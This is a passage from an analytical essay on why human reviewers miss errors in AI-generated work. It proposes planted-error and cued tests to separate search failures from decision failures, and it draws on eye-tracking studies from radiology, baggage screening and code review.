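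Written criteria probably help raters agree. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* measured how consistently pairs of AI models graded the clinical importance of facts. Their agreement on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.177 without a written guide and 0.662 with one, although the models and the facts also differed between the two tests. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, a second researcher independently coded 24 percent of the material and agreed with the first on 75 percent of that portion (kappa 0.632). The researchers were classifying messages and tests rather than stages of failure, so raters using the four questions might agree more or less often. A trial on about twenty misses would show which questions raters interpret differently.

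### The objection from comprehension

The scheme assumes that a reviewer finds the evidence and then judges it, but comprehension may mix the two stages, because a reader may need to understand the whole before any part looks wrong. Research on code review gives this objection considerable support. In 23 of the 25 reviews that Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues observed, the reviewer began by building up context. Reviewers also formed an idea of what the change should contain and compared the code with it. A reviewer without that idea could look at a faulty line and have nothing to compare it with.

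Reviewers' judgements also affect where they search. Gullstrand Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfältt (2025), in *Code Review as Decision-Making*, analyzed 34 reviews by ten participants. After orienting themselves, the reviewers repeatedly worked out what a piece of code did, assessed it and decided what to do next, which could include looking for more information. A reviewer who wrongly concludes that a change can't affect billing won't open the billing file. Under the scheme, this counts as a search failure, but a mistaken judgement caused it, so extra time might not help.

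Reviewers can also miss a flaw because they are looking for something else. Developers who found the SQL injection flaw only after the warning mostly said they had needed a reminder to think about security. One had been looking mainly for good programming practice. If these developers had read the faulty line, their miss would count as a recognition or decision failure under the scheme, even though a reminder of what to look for was enough to correct it.

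The scheme can still work despite this objection if the labels describe only what evidence the reviewer had seen by the end of the review, not the order of their thoughts or the cause of the miss. Whether the labels are useful then depends on how small the minimum evidence is. One way to check is to show that evidence to a colleague who knows the subject but hasn't read the rest of the output. If the colleague can explain the error, a reviewer didn't need to understand the whole output to find it. If the colleague also needs the design document, that document belongs in the evidence.

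For some errors, the evidence is nearly the entire output. A report can mislead by giving too much space to good news, even if every sentence is true. A program can have a poor overall design without a single faulty line, and a legal argument can weaken slightly at each step. Reaching the evidence then means reading and understanding the whole output, so a low S gives little indication of where the reviewer should have looked.

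Omissions are also hard to judge when nobody has agreed on what the output should contain. A short clinical note can properly leave out much of a conversation, so without a list of required facts, two raters may disagree about whether anything is missing. Giving reviewers the same list may also help. Standards can even change during a review. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people checking the work of a computer-use agent and found that their ideas of a correct result were subjective and shifted over time. If a reviewer accepts an answer and later changes their mind about what the question required, raters can record that the reviewer accepted it, but they have no fixed standard for calling it a decision failure.

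## Measuring both stages with planted errors and a cued test

Classifying individual misses requires records of what each reviewer looked at, which many teams don't keep. These teams can still estimate S and D for a group of reviewers with two tests. In an ordinary review, reviewers must find planted errors themselves, so the share they report estimates S × D. In a cued test, the tester marks a passage and asks only whether it is wrong, so the share of errors they recognize estimates D. Dividing the first share by the second estimates S.

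### The procedure

1. Sample outputs that the reviewers would normally receive. Have someone who won't take part check them against their sources and list the natural errors.
2. Write the planted errors and record each one's type, location and minimum evidence. Insert them into some of the outputs and leave the rest alone.
3. Pick clean passages that match the planted errors in kind of claim, length and position. These are the controls.
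4. Hand out the outputs as ordinary work, with the usual deadline, tools and instructions. Count a hit only when a reviewer identifies the planted error itself, and count how many of the matched clean passages reviewers report.
5. Afterwards, show reviewers matched errors and clean passages that they haven't seen before, with the minimum evidence on the screen. Ask the same question about each: "Is this correct?"
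6. Remove every planted error and check the removals against the record from step 2 before releasing anything.

The cue should show reviewers where to look without revealing what is wrong. For a contradiction, the tester marks both passages. For a sourced claim, the tester marks the claim and the source passage that confirms or refutes it. Omissions are harder to cue because pointing to a missing fact nearly reveals the answer. One solution is to show reviewers a fact from the transcript beside the finished note and ask whether the note should have included it. Facts that the note properly left out can then serve as the clean controls.

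### A worked estimate

Suppose reviewers report 104 of 200 planted errors in ordinary review and recognize 160 of 200 matched errors in the cued test.

hit rate = 104/200 = 0.52

D = 160/200 = 0.80

S = 0.52/0.80 = 0.65

Out of every 100 errors, the reviewers never reach 35, which are search failures. They reach the other 65 but misjudge a fifth of them, which adds 13 decision failures and brings the total missed to 48. Perfect judgement would raise their hit rate to 65 percent, and perfect search would raise it to 80 percent.

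These are estimates from samples. The interval for S depends on the uncertainty in both tests, and a common approximation works with its logarithm:

standard error of ln S = √[(1 − hit rate)/hits + (1 − D)/recognized]

Here that is √(0.48/104 + 0.20/160), or about 0.077. Multiplying and dividing 0.65 by exp(1.96 × 0.077) gives a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.56 to 0.76. The table compares this test with one a quarter of the size.

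| | Estimate | 95% interval, 200 errors per test | 95% interval, 50 errors per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.52 | 0.45 to 0.59 | 0.38 to 0.66 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 | 0.69 to 0.91 |
| S | 0.65 | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.48 to 0.88 |
| Search failures per 100 errors | 35 | 24 to 44 | 12 to 52 |
| Decision failures per 100 errors | 13 | 8 to 18 | 3 to 23 |

With 200 errors in each test, the team can be fairly confident that search failures are the larger problem, but with 50 it can't. If a team divides its 200 errors equally among four types to get a separate estimate for each, its intervals will be about as wide as those in the last column.

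Even the narrower intervals understate the uncertainty, because they treat every error as an independent trial. Reviewers differ, so 20 results from one person provide less information than 20 results from 20 people. If ten reviewers each supply 20 results per test, and results from the same reviewer have a correlation of 0.1, the interval for S widens to between 0.50 and 0.84. Inspectors in the FAA study differed enough to cause the same problem. The researchers worked out the length of crack that each inspector would find 90 percent of the time. They calculated that a second group of twelve would need a typical length 27 percent shorter or 37 percent longer for a standard test to distinguish it from the first. Adding reviewers will therefore often improve the estimate more than giving each reviewer more errors.

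For sourced claims, a second version of the cued test can divide search failures into failures to choose the faulty claim for checking and failures to find the relevant passage in its source. Suppose reviewers recognize 80 percent of errors when they see both the claim and the passage, but only 60 percent when the tester marks the claim and leaves them to find the passage. They must be finding the passage about 75 percent of the time (0.60/0.80). If they report 52 percent in ordinary review, they choose the faulty claim for checking about 87 percent of the time (0.52/0.60). S is still 0.65, but most of the search failures happen after the reviewer has opened the source.

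### When the cue makes reviewers more suspicious

Marking a passage suggests that something is wrong with it. If this makes reviewers more willing to call it an error, the cued test overstates D, and dividing by D makes S too low. The team would then mistake some decision failures for search failures.

Reports on clean passages can show whether reviewers changed their criterion between the cued test and ordinary review. Suppose they wrongly report 20 percent of the clean passages in the cued test, so F is 0.20 and d′ is 0.84 + 0.84, or 1.68. If they used the same criterion in ordinary review and reached 65 percent of the clean passages, they should have wrongly reported 13 percent of all clean passages (0.65 × 0.20). A lower figure suggests that they demanded more evidence when no one pointed them to a passage.

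The team can correct for this by assuming that the cue changed the criterion but left sensitivity alone. It then looks for values of S, D and F that meet three conditions:

S × D = 0.52

S × F = share of clean passages reported in ordinary review

z(D) − z(F) = 1.68

The table shows how the diagnosis changes with the number of false alarms in ordinary review. The hit rate and the results of the cued test are the same in every row.

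| Clean passages reported in ordinary review | F | D | S | Search failures per 100 errors | Decision failures per 100 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.0% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 35 | 13 |
| 10.5% | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 30 | 18 |
| 7.9% | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 21 | 27 |
| 6.3% | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 11 | 37 |

By the third row, decision failures outnumber search failures. A team that put only errors in its cued test could not detect this. The test would also give a perfect score to anyone who marked every passage as wrong, as Inspector 6 in effect did with the rivets he stopped at.

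The correction assumes that reviewers reach clean passages as often as faulty ones, which is sometimes badly wrong. The aircraft inspectors stopped at 44 to 69 percent of the cracked rivets but only 2 to 14 percent of the sound ones, because a crack can catch the eye before anyone decides to examine it. In such a task, inspectors may raise few false alarms only because they rarely stop at sound rivets. The assumption is more plausible when a faulty claim looks normal until someone opens the source. Where the assumption is doubtful, the team should report both the corrected and uncorrected figures and treat the gap as part of the uncertainty.

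Another approach avoids singling out any passage. Hout, Walenchok and colleagues (2015), in *Failures of Perception in the Low-Prevalence Effect*, compared ordinary visual search with rapid serial presentation, in which items appear quickly one after another. Rapid presentation removes most of the search because viewers don't have to choose where to look next, so the remaining misses are mainly failures to recognize what was on the screen. They concluded that people miss rare targets partly because they fail to perceive them, and not only because they stop looking too soon.

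A tester could present a report in the same way, one claim at a time with its evidence, and ask for a verdict on each. Reviewers would need about as long per claim as they normally take, since rushed judgements would understate D. The main drawback is the number of verdicts, since a test with 200 errors and ten clean claims for every faulty one needs 2,200.

Whichever form the cued test takes, the tester shouldn't announce how many passages are wrong. *Signal Detection Theory in the Analysis and Optimisation of Industrial Inspection Tasks* (Embrey, 1976) found that people in laboratory inspection tasks adjusted their criterion to a change in the defect rate during a session if warned of it, and between sessions if they got feedback. The tester should therefore withhold feedback on individual answers until both tests are over.

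### Choosing errors that resemble real ones

Airports already plant errors in live work. A system called threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate to take extra training and pass a test before they resume work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average hit rate of 88 percent at the airport it studied. A hit rate is S × D, so a low one doesn't show whether the screener needs help with searching or with deciding.

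The 88 percent is probably also too high for real threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the projected images, and the screeners judged about a third of them unrealistic. Some threats appeared to pass through other objects, lay at an odd angle, or were in places where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The screeners judged 65 percent of the images of loose items in trays unrealistic, compared with 8 percent of the images of bags. The researchers expect unrealistic images to be easier to detect than real threats, but they still consider the system useful for comparing screeners, because people who do better on projected threats also do better on a certification test.

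Planted errors in text can also be easier to spot than real ones. If a tester changes a revenue figure but leaves the growth rate calculated from it, the page contains a contradiction. An AI system that misread the revenue figure would often calculate the growth rate from the wrong number, so the page would be consistent. A sentence the tester wrote may also stand out from the AI's prose. A better source is the team's own record of errors found after approval, which testers can re-create in similar outputs. This record still omits errors that nobody has noticed, which may be the hardest to find.

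Planted errors can also be too unfamiliar. Inspector 2, who had dismissed so many cracked rivets on the test panels, found 12 of the 13 flaws on the Boeing 737 that the FAA researchers considered obvious, which was one of the best results. The researchers think the cracks in the panels probably didn't look the way he expected. A manager who had seen only the panel results might have sent him for judgement training that he didn't need for real aircraft.

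Eleven of the inspectors also inspected 98 structural clips in the roof of the fuselage, 24 of which had cracks. They each found between 12 and 21 of the cracked clips, and the number they found had no significant relation to their scores on the panels. An S measured on AI-written market reports may therefore be a poor guide to the same reviewers' work on contracts, even if the planted errors in both are realistic.

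If nearly anyone who looks at an error will recognize it, D is close to 1 and the hit rate directly estimates S. The 13 obvious flaws on the aircraft were errors of this kind, and the inspectors found 72 percent of them on average. A team could check the S from its cued test against the hit rate on a few planted errors that are just as obvious, such as a paragraph that names the wrong company. The two may differ because glaring errors attract attention that subtle ones don't.

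Planted errors also need some distance between them. All twelve inspectors reported one of the 13 flaws, a frame broken in two, but only three reported a clearly visible crack about five inches away. At least one inspector moved on after finding the break, remarking that the whole frame would need repair anyway. A reviewer who sends back a paragraph because of one planted error may likewise see no reason to list a second.

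### Keeping the two tests apart

Testing reviewers twice on the same errors saves effort but makes it harder to tell search failures from decision failures. Larissa Braz and colleagues did this with 146 developers in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*. Each developer reviewed code with either the SQL injection flaw or a failure to reject negative amounts. Those who missed the error looked again after being told that the code contained a vulnerability, but not its type or location.

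| Planted flaw | Developers | Found at first | Found after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 | 13 | 15 |
| Negative amounts accepted | 66 | 14 | 7 | 45 |

If the second look were a cued test, S would be 0.80 for SQL injection (52/65) and 0.67 for negative amounts (14/21). But the warned developers still had to find the flaw, so some of the 60 who never found it may have had a search failure both times. In eight of the explanations for missing the negative amounts, the developer said they had mistaken a different planted bug for the vulnerability.

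It is also hard to tell why the 20 people succeeded on the second look, because they had extra time as well as a warning. Some would probably have found the flaw on a second look without the warning. Wolfe (2024) found that most misses in a basic search task seemed to be random rather than tied to particular targets or places, so a person who misses something once may well catch it the next time. The experiment also had no version of the code without a vulnerability, so it can't show how many people would have reported a flaw just because they were told there was one.

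A later experiment by the same group, *Less is More*, avoided the second look by giving separate groups different instructions. Of 33 developers who got no special instructions, 3 percent noticed that an error message would write users' passwords to a log, and 21 percent noticed the outdated MD5 algorithm. Of 41 asked to look for security problems, 46 percent found the first flaw and 61 percent the second. Again, nobody told the developers where the flaws were, so the comparison shows the effect of knowing what kind of error to look for and doesn't isolate D.

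That effect is large enough that the wording of a cue matters. A reviewer shown the MD5 line and asked "Is this secure?" may recognize a flaw they would have accepted if asked "Is this correct?" The more specific question would inflate D and make search look worse than it is.

The uninstructed developers also gave different reasons for missing the two flaws. They mostly said they missed the leaked passwords because they had been concentrating on something other than security or had overlooked the code. Their most common reason for missing the MD5 flaw was a lack of knowledge or experience. People's accounts of their own misses are weak evidence, but these suggest that review can fail at different stages for two errors in the same 160 lines.

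In a crossed design, the tester divides the planted errors into sets A and B and randomly assigns the reviewers to two groups. The first group encounters set A in ordinary review and judges set B in the cued test, and the second group does the reverse. Every reviewer and every error contributes to both estimates, which makes them comparable, and nobody sees the same error twice. Both groups do the ordinary review first, because the cued test reveals what kinds of errors the tester tends to plant.

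Using different people for the two tests also works if both groups are large. With small groups, a difference in ability between them could be mistaken for a search failure.

### How often to plant errors, and how to remove them

The planted error rate should be close to the real one because people behave differently when targets are rare. They stop searching sooner and demand more evidence, as Cox (2026) explains in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that real targets turn up in well under 1 percent of cancer screens and baggage checks, but half of the 40 bags in the test that Ghylin and colleagues analyzed contained a bomb. Using so many bombs makes data collection efficient, but screeners who encounter them that often may not search as they would on a normal shift.

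Planting errors at a realistic rate requires many outputs. To test 200 planted errors, a team needs 10,000 outputs if one in 50 contains a planted error, but only 1,000 if one in five does. A team that can't wait for 10,000 outputs can use the higher rate and treat the resulting hit rate as an upper estimate. Natural errors also add to the error rate that reviewers experience, so if 5 percent of outputs already contain one, planting errors in another 5 percent roughly doubles that rate.

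Planting errors can also change what reviewers look for. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to search for a T among Ls when only one display in ten contained a T. For 50 of the students, one block of the task also included 50 extra displays that all contained a T, each followed by feedback. These students found more of the ordinary Ts in that block than in a block without the extra displays.

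When Becker and colleagues used two targets, the benefit for each depended on how often the extra displays contained it. Eye tracking suggested that people's attention shifted towards things that resembled the more frequently planted target, while the number of items they inspected stayed the same. A team that plants mostly wrong figures may therefore raise S for wrong figures but leave omissions as hard to find as before. Withholding feedback probably wouldn't prevent this, because the benefit seemed to come from targets appearing more common. The best protection is to plant each type of error in about the proportion in which it occurs naturally.

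At an airport, the projected threat exists only on the screener's monitor, so nothing has to be removed from the bag afterwards. Errors planted in AI outputs must also be kept out of the version that is released. The tester can plant them in a review copy, transfer the reviewer's corrections of real errors to the original, and release the original. Editing the planted error out of the reviewed copy is riskier, because the reviewer may have rewritten the sentence around it or repeated the wrong figure in a summary. For code, the tester can use a separate branch that nobody can merge into the product. For clinical notes, using archived cases avoids any risk to a patient, though reviewers may take less care if they know the notes are old.

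### Where the estimate can mislead

Planted errors that are too easy can distort the diagnosis as well as the hit rate. Suppose reviewers reach natural errors as often as planted ones, so S is still 0.65, but recognize only half of the natural errors they reach. Their hit rate on natural errors is then about 33 percent. Of every 100 natural errors, 35 are missed through search failures and about 33 through decision failures, although the estimate of decision failures from planted errors was only 13. If reviewers report a much smaller share of the natural errors listed in step 1 than of the planted ones, the planted errors are probably too easy.

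That list also helps keep the false-alarm count accurate, because a reviewer who reports a supposedly clean passage may be right. Someone should recheck the evidence for every apparent false alarm before the team calculates F.

Reviewers who know they are being tested may work more carefully than usual. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which recording people on video improved their detection of targets. In ordinary review, extra care would raise the hit rate and inflate the estimate of S. The tester can reduce this effect by telling reviewers that planted errors are a permanent part of the job and never announcing when they will appear. Nobody can disguise the cued test, however, so reviewers may be most careful during it, which would inflate D and lower the estimate of S.

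The calculation also counts recognition failures as search failures, because a reviewer who glanced at a wrong figure for half a second in ordinary review may well recognize a similar one after a proper look in the cued test. *Fixated but Failed to See* reports that the chance of looking directly at a target and failing to report it has ranged from 2 to 34 percent across studies, although this range includes decision failures too. Gaze data can be used to check how often the reviewer had looked at the error in apparent search failures.

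Response failures, in which reviewers recognize an error but don't report it, are also counted as search failures. Calling a passage wrong has no consequences in a cued test, but in ordinary work it may lead to an argument with a colleague or a missed deadline. If reviewers report only 90 percent of the errors they recognize, the true S in the worked example is 0.52/(0.80 × 0.90), or 0.72, rather than 0.65. Asking reviewers in private whether they noticed anything they chose not to report gives a rough estimate of this effect.

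A cue can also make an error harder to judge. A reviewer sent straight to a figure on page nine of a report hasn't read the definition on page two that makes the figure wrong. The estimate of D is then too low and the estimate of S too high, and the estimate of S may even exceed 1, the maximum possible value. A small excess may be chance, but a large one suggests the tester left something out of the minimum evidence.

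## Using gaze and activity records to classify misses

The cued test estimates only how many of a team's misses were search failures. Records of what each reviewer looked at can show which misses those were. The most detailed records come from an eye tracker, which shines infrared light on the eyes, films the reflections and calculates where on the screen the person is looking. The gaze moves in quick jumps separated by pauses called fixations.

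### From dwell time to a label

The researcher draws a region around the error and adds up the time the reader's gaze rested inside it, which is called the dwell time. A miss with no fixation in the region counts as a search failure. Among the other misses, those with dwell times above a set threshold count as decision failures, and the rest count as recognition failures.

Studies differ in how they draw the region and where they set the threshold. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* (Brunyé, Drew and colleagues, 2019) reports that Kundel, Nodine and Carmody, in their 1978 study of chest X-rays, counted fixations within 2.8 degrees of a lung nodule and set the threshold at 600 milliseconds. On a screen 60 centimeters away, that region is a circle about 6 centimeters across. In *Looking for cancer*, Donovan and Litchfield (2013) drew a rectangle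 1.5 times the nodule's diameter and used a threshold of 1,000 milliseconds, which they took from a study of mammograms. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the threshold at about half a second.

A threshold is used because dismissing normal tissue is usually quick and weighing something suspicious takes longer. Manning, Ethell and Donovan (2004), in *Detection or decision errors?*, found this pattern among radiologists, who made 80 percent of their correct decisions to pass healthy tissue within a second but took longer over nearly 80 percent of their decisions to report a nodule, right or wrong. One second therefore separates the two fairly well. But since the radiologists made the rest of their reports after a look of a second or less, some misses with a short dwell time may also be quick but genuine decisions.

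Changing the time threshold moves misses between recognition failures and decision failures, but it doesn't change the number of search failures, which depends on the size of the region. A team that doubts its time threshold can still trust its count of search failures if it drew the regions sensibly.

Neither setting transfers directly to text. A circle 6 centimeters across would cover about a dozen lines of a single-spaced report, so a reviewer could be recorded as looking at a wrong figure while reading a different paragraph. A 20-word sentence takes about five seconds to read at 240 words a minute, so a one-second threshold would classify nearly every misread sentence as a decision failure. A better baseline is the time the same reviewer spends on correct sentences of similar length. A dwell time close to that baseline suggests that the reviewer read the sentence, but only extra time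 or a return to it suggests that they evaluated it.

Each passage in the minimum evidence also needs its own region, because a long look at a claim doesn't show that the reviewer saw the filing that disproves it.

### What the radiology studies found

Manning and colleagues asked seven experienced radiologists to look for lung nodules in 120 chest X-rays. They tracked the eyes of four of them on 45 of the images, which contained 33 nodules. The seven radiologists missed 27 percent of the nodules in the test. The four tracked radiologists had looked at every nodule they missed, for an average of 3.1 seconds, half the average for nodules they reported. In 65 percent of these misses the look lasted more than a second, so Manning and colleagues attributed most misses to decision failures.

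The missed nodules were also about as conspicuous as the detected ones, on a measure that combined size, contrast and edge sharpness. This suggests that the radiologists had trouble telling nodules from normal anatomy that resembles them, although the researchers acknowledge that their nodules covered a limited range. The conditions also made searching easier, since the radiologists had up to 40 minutes for each set of 40 images and a chest X-ray fits on one screen. The study tracked only four people, so the absence of search failures may not hold for radiologists in general.

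Donovan and Litchfield tracked the gaze of more people as they read 30 chest X-rays containing 28 nodules. Their ten experts missed 77 of 280 chances to report a nodule. Of those misses, 17 percent were search failures, 48 percent recognition failures and 35 percent decision failures. Ten third-year radiography students had the same share of search failures, but 54 percent of their misses were decision failures. The experts spent less time looking at nodules in general (3.1 seconds on average, against 4.3 for the students), so a fixed time threshold may have misclassified more of their decision failures as recognition failures.

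Readers sometimes miss an abnormality because it is nearly impossible to see. Kavuri, Gifford and Das (2026), in *Changes in Visual Attention Patterns for Detection Tasks*, checked for this by adding a cued test to the gaze record. Six physicists and engineers looked for lesions in single slices from simulated breast scans. One of them later rated the same images with a box showing where to look. The researchers classed a lesion as visible only if its rating was higher than 90 percent of the ratings for boxes with no lesion. The six missed 44 percent of the lesions on average. Lesions that were not visible made up 25 of those 44 percentage points, decision failures made up 11, and recognition and search failures made up 4 each.

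Without the cued test, classifying misses by gaze alone would have spread the invisible lesions across the other three categories. Some would have counted as search failures, although looking at them would not have helped. Similarly, if a reviewer never opens a statistical appendix that they couldn't have understood, the miss is a search failure, but extra time wouldn't prevent it. The study's weak point is that one person made all the visibility ratings.

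Search failures were much more common in a study of computed tomography (CT), which produces a stack of cross-sections that the radiologist scrolls through. Rubin, Roos and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing search, recognition, and decision in the detection of lung nodules*, had 13 radiologists read 40 chest scans containing 157 artificial nodules, each 5 millimeters wide. The researchers counted a nodule as reached if it lay within 50 pixels, or about 3 centimeters, of any point where the radiologist had looked. This limit was wide enough to include 990 of the radiologists' 992 correct detections.

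On average, the radiologists searched 27 percent of the lung in a little over three minutes. Each reached between 86 and 143 nodules. Those who searched more of the lung tended to find more nodules (r = 0.62), but the share of reached nodules that they reported also varied widely. The table compares the radiologists with the lowest and highest reporting rates.

| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
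| Nodules reached, of 157 | 100 | 124 |
| Nodules reported | 47 | 103 |
| S | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Share of reached nodules reported (D) | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| Misses never reached | 57 | 33 |
| Misses after reaching the nodule | 53 | 21 |

Search failures made up 61 percent of the second radiologist's misses and 52 percent of the first's, although the second searched better. The second radiologist's share was higher only because that radiologist made so few mistakes after reaching a nodule. A manager comparing reviewers should therefore look at the number of search failures per 100 errors in the material, since a high share can simply result from good judgement.

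The 13 radiologists together reported 49 percent of the nodules. According to Wu and Wolfe, they reached 75 percent of the nodules on average, so about half of the misses were search failures. The next table compares this result with the other studies.

| Study | Images | Time threshold | Search | Recognition | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kundel, Nodine and Carmody (1978) | Chest X-rays | 600 milliseconds | 30% | 25% | 45% |
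| Manning and colleagues | Chest X-rays | 1 second | 0% | 35% | 65% |
| Donovan and Litchfield, experts | Chest X-rays | 1 second | 17% | 48% | 35% |
| Kavuri and colleagues, visible lesions | Single breast slices | 1 second, or repeated fixations | 21% | 21% | 58% |
| Rubin and colleagues | Chest CT | None | About 49% | About 51% with decision | |

*Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* cites estimates that 24 to 36 percent of missed targets in mammograms, which are also flat images, come from not searching the relevant area. The 30 percent from the 1978 study of chest X-rays falls within that range.

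The balance between search and decision failures can also change with the task. People who find one abnormality in an image often miss a second. In one chest X-ray study that Wu and Wolfe describe, 58 percent of these misses were decision failures and very few were search failures. In some kinds of abdominal X-ray, though, they tended to be search failures.

### Why larger images shift the balance towards search

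A stack of images contains far more to look at than a single X-ray, and radiologists don't have time to look directly at every part of every slice, so they rely partly on peripheral vision. In UC Santa Barbara's *Three-Dimensional Disadvantage*, the vision scientist Miguel Eckstein explains that people detected small targets well near where they were looking but much less well in peripheral vision. Large targets were easier to notice, and people found them more often in three-dimensional images than in flat ones.

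Better images could also reduce decision failures. Wu and Wolfe point out that a nodule made ambiguous by overlapping tissue in an X-ray can be clear in a CT scan. Search failures would then make up a larger share of misses even if radiologists searched as well as before. This doesn't seem to explain the results from Rubin's team, whose radiologists reported about 65 percent of the nodules their gaze reached. In the X-ray study by Manning's team, the full group of radiologists reported 73 percent of the nodules, and the gaze of those who were tracked reached every nodule they missed. The CT readers' judgement was no better, so the larger share of search failures came from reaching fewer nodules. The comparison is rough because the CT nodules were artificial and mostly smaller.

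Radiologists cope with the extra volume in different ways. Drew and colleagues (2013) tracked the gaze of 24 radiologists as they looked for nodules in CT scans. One group, the "drillers", kept their eyes on one part of the lung while scrolling quickly through the stack. The others, the "scanners", looked widely across each slice and scrolled slowly. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance* reports that the drillers read about 45 chest scans a week and the scanners about 20, so it is hard to separate any benefit of drilling from the effect of practice. Wu and Wolfe see signs in this study that search failures are more common in CT than in X-rays, but say that nobody has yet done the studies needed to settle this.

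A reviewer can see only a small part of a CT scan at a time, and the same is true of a report with thirty sources or a code change across forty files. Search failures will probably make up a larger share of misses in these outputs than in a one-page summary, though the radiology studies can't confirm this.

### Looking without seeing, and seeing without looking

Drew and colleagues also put a picture of a gorilla into the last CT scan. It was easy to see for anyone looking for it, but 20 of the 24 radiologists didn't notice it. Their eyes rested on it for 329 milliseconds on average, so most of these misses look like recognition failures. The radiologists were searching for small, round, white spots, and their attention was tuned to those features. A gorilla is a poor stand-in for a real medical finding because no radiologist has reason to expect one, but AI outputs can also contain kinds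 of errors that the reviewer doesn't expect.

People can also take in things they haven't looked at directly. In one experiment that Wu and Wolfe describe, people saw a chest X-ray for 300 milliseconds, about the length of one fixation. They detected nodules 5 degrees from where they were looking about half as often as nodules in the center. A person may therefore have partly examined a region without fixating on it. Wu and Wolfe advise caution about any claim that a person examined a certain percentage of an image. They are more confident in comparisons, such as a finding that people covered more of the image under one condition than another.

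This problem is smaller for text. Wu and Wolfe note that people can read letters only in a narrow area around the point they are looking at. If a reviewer's gaze never came near a paragraph, they almost certainly didn't read it. A chart or a wrongly placed heading is more like an X-ray, since a reviewer might notice something odd about it without looking directly at it.

Long dwell times are harder to interpret. Brunyé and colleagues list several influences on how long a fixation lasts, including how difficult the material is to process and how long the next eye movement takes to plan. A reviewer who spends twelve seconds on a sentence may be weighing whether it is true, trying to work out what it means, or staring at it while thinking about something else. Comparing the dwell time with that for a correct sentence of the same length and difficulty helps account for the effort of understanding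 the sentence, but not for inattention.

Two looks of the same length can also differ in what the person gets from them. Alexander, Waite and colleagues (2026), in *Microsaccade Dynamics Enhance Nodule Detection and Discriminate Reader Expertise Levels*, tracked 26 people with varying levels of training as they searched 148 chest X-rays. They measured microsaccades, which are tiny involuntary eye movements. When people found the nodule, their fixations on it contained more microsaccades than their fixations elsewhere. When they missed it, there was no such difference. The researchers conclude that the length of a look is not enough to explain detection.

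That conclusion may well be right, but the experiment doesn't establish what the microsaccades do. The researchers compared fixations of equal length only in trials where people found the nodule, because there were too few fixations on missed nodules. The extra microsaccades could help people recognize a nodule or result from having recognized it.

In *Non-Conscious Detection of "Missed" Lung Nodules by Radiologists*, DiGirolamo, Sorcini and colleagues (2025) looked for physical responses to nodules that people didn't report. Six experienced radiologists and six people with no medical training searched 18 chest CT scans, nine of which contained a total of 16 nodules. The radiologists missed 59 percent of the nodules on average. Their gaze rested on the missed nodules for an average of 228 milliseconds, compared with 175 milliseconds at the same locations in normal scans. Their pupils were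 also about 7 percent larger in area, which the researchers treat as a sign of arousal. The untrained people showed no significant difference in either measure. The researchers conclude that the radiologists' visual systems detected nodules that the radiologists never consciously considered.

An average of 228 milliseconds is below all the usual thresholds, so a typical miss of this kind would count as a recognition failure, even though part of the recognition process had already succeeded if DiGirolamo and colleagues are right. But a 53-millisecond difference between averages isn't enough to tell what happened in any one miss. The pupil results also look noisy. The untrained group's pupils were about 17 percent smaller at missed nodules than at normal tissue. That difference was larger than the radiologists' but not statistically significant.

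There is less evidence from code. *Challenging the Eye-Mind Link Hypothesis* (Lopez, 2025) questioned the assumption that people understand whatever they are looking at. It compared where 30 students looked during three Java debugging exercises. Between 17 and 20 students solved each exercise. Fixation maps looked similar for students who solved an exercise and those who didn't, which suggests that a student can look near the faulty line and still pick another one.

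A statistical test found no significant difference between the groups in one exercise but clear differences in the other two, and Lopez takes both outcomes as evidence against the assumption. The maps also pool the fixations of many students, so they don't show how long any one student looked at an error they missed. The study is weak support for the idea that programmers look at bugs without noticing them, and unlike some other gaze studies, it didn't use AI-written code.

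Despite these limits, gaze data can correct the estimates from a cued test. In the worked example with 200 planted errors, the cued test attributed 70 of the 96 misses to search. Suppose an eye tracker shows that the reviewers never looked at 40 of the errors. About 30 of the apparent search failures must then be other failures, such as recognition or response failures. Giving reviewers more time to cover the document would prevent few of them.

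### What cheaper records can prove

Most teams won't use eye trackers, but their software may already record which files a reviewer opened, how far they scrolled and which tests they ran. These records are most useful for showing what the reviewer didn't see.

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Source or file never opened | The reviewer didn't see evidence found only there | Whether they would have recognized the error |
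| Source link clicked or file opened | The reviewer had access to the evidence | Whether they found and read the passage |
| Scroll position | Which passages never appeared on the screen | Which of the displayed lines they read |
| Time per section | Whether there was time to read all of it | What the reviewer did with that time |
| Test run, with its input and result | Whether the test produced evidence of the defect | Whether they read and understood the result |
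| Comment or calculation about the item | That the reviewer weighed it | Whether they had seen all the evidence |

An unopened source proves a search failure only if the reviewer couldn't have seen the evidence elsewhere. The AI output may have quoted the decisive passage, or the reviewer may have had a printed copy or read the source in another browser. Before assigning a code, raters should check for these possibilities and confirm that the software records every way of opening a file, including previews.

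A record that the reviewer opened the source proves much less. The reviewer may have clicked the link, seen a 90-page filing and closed it again, or left it open for twenty minutes while on the phone. The record rules out a failure to open the source, but the reviewer may still have failed to find the passage or misjudged it after reading it.

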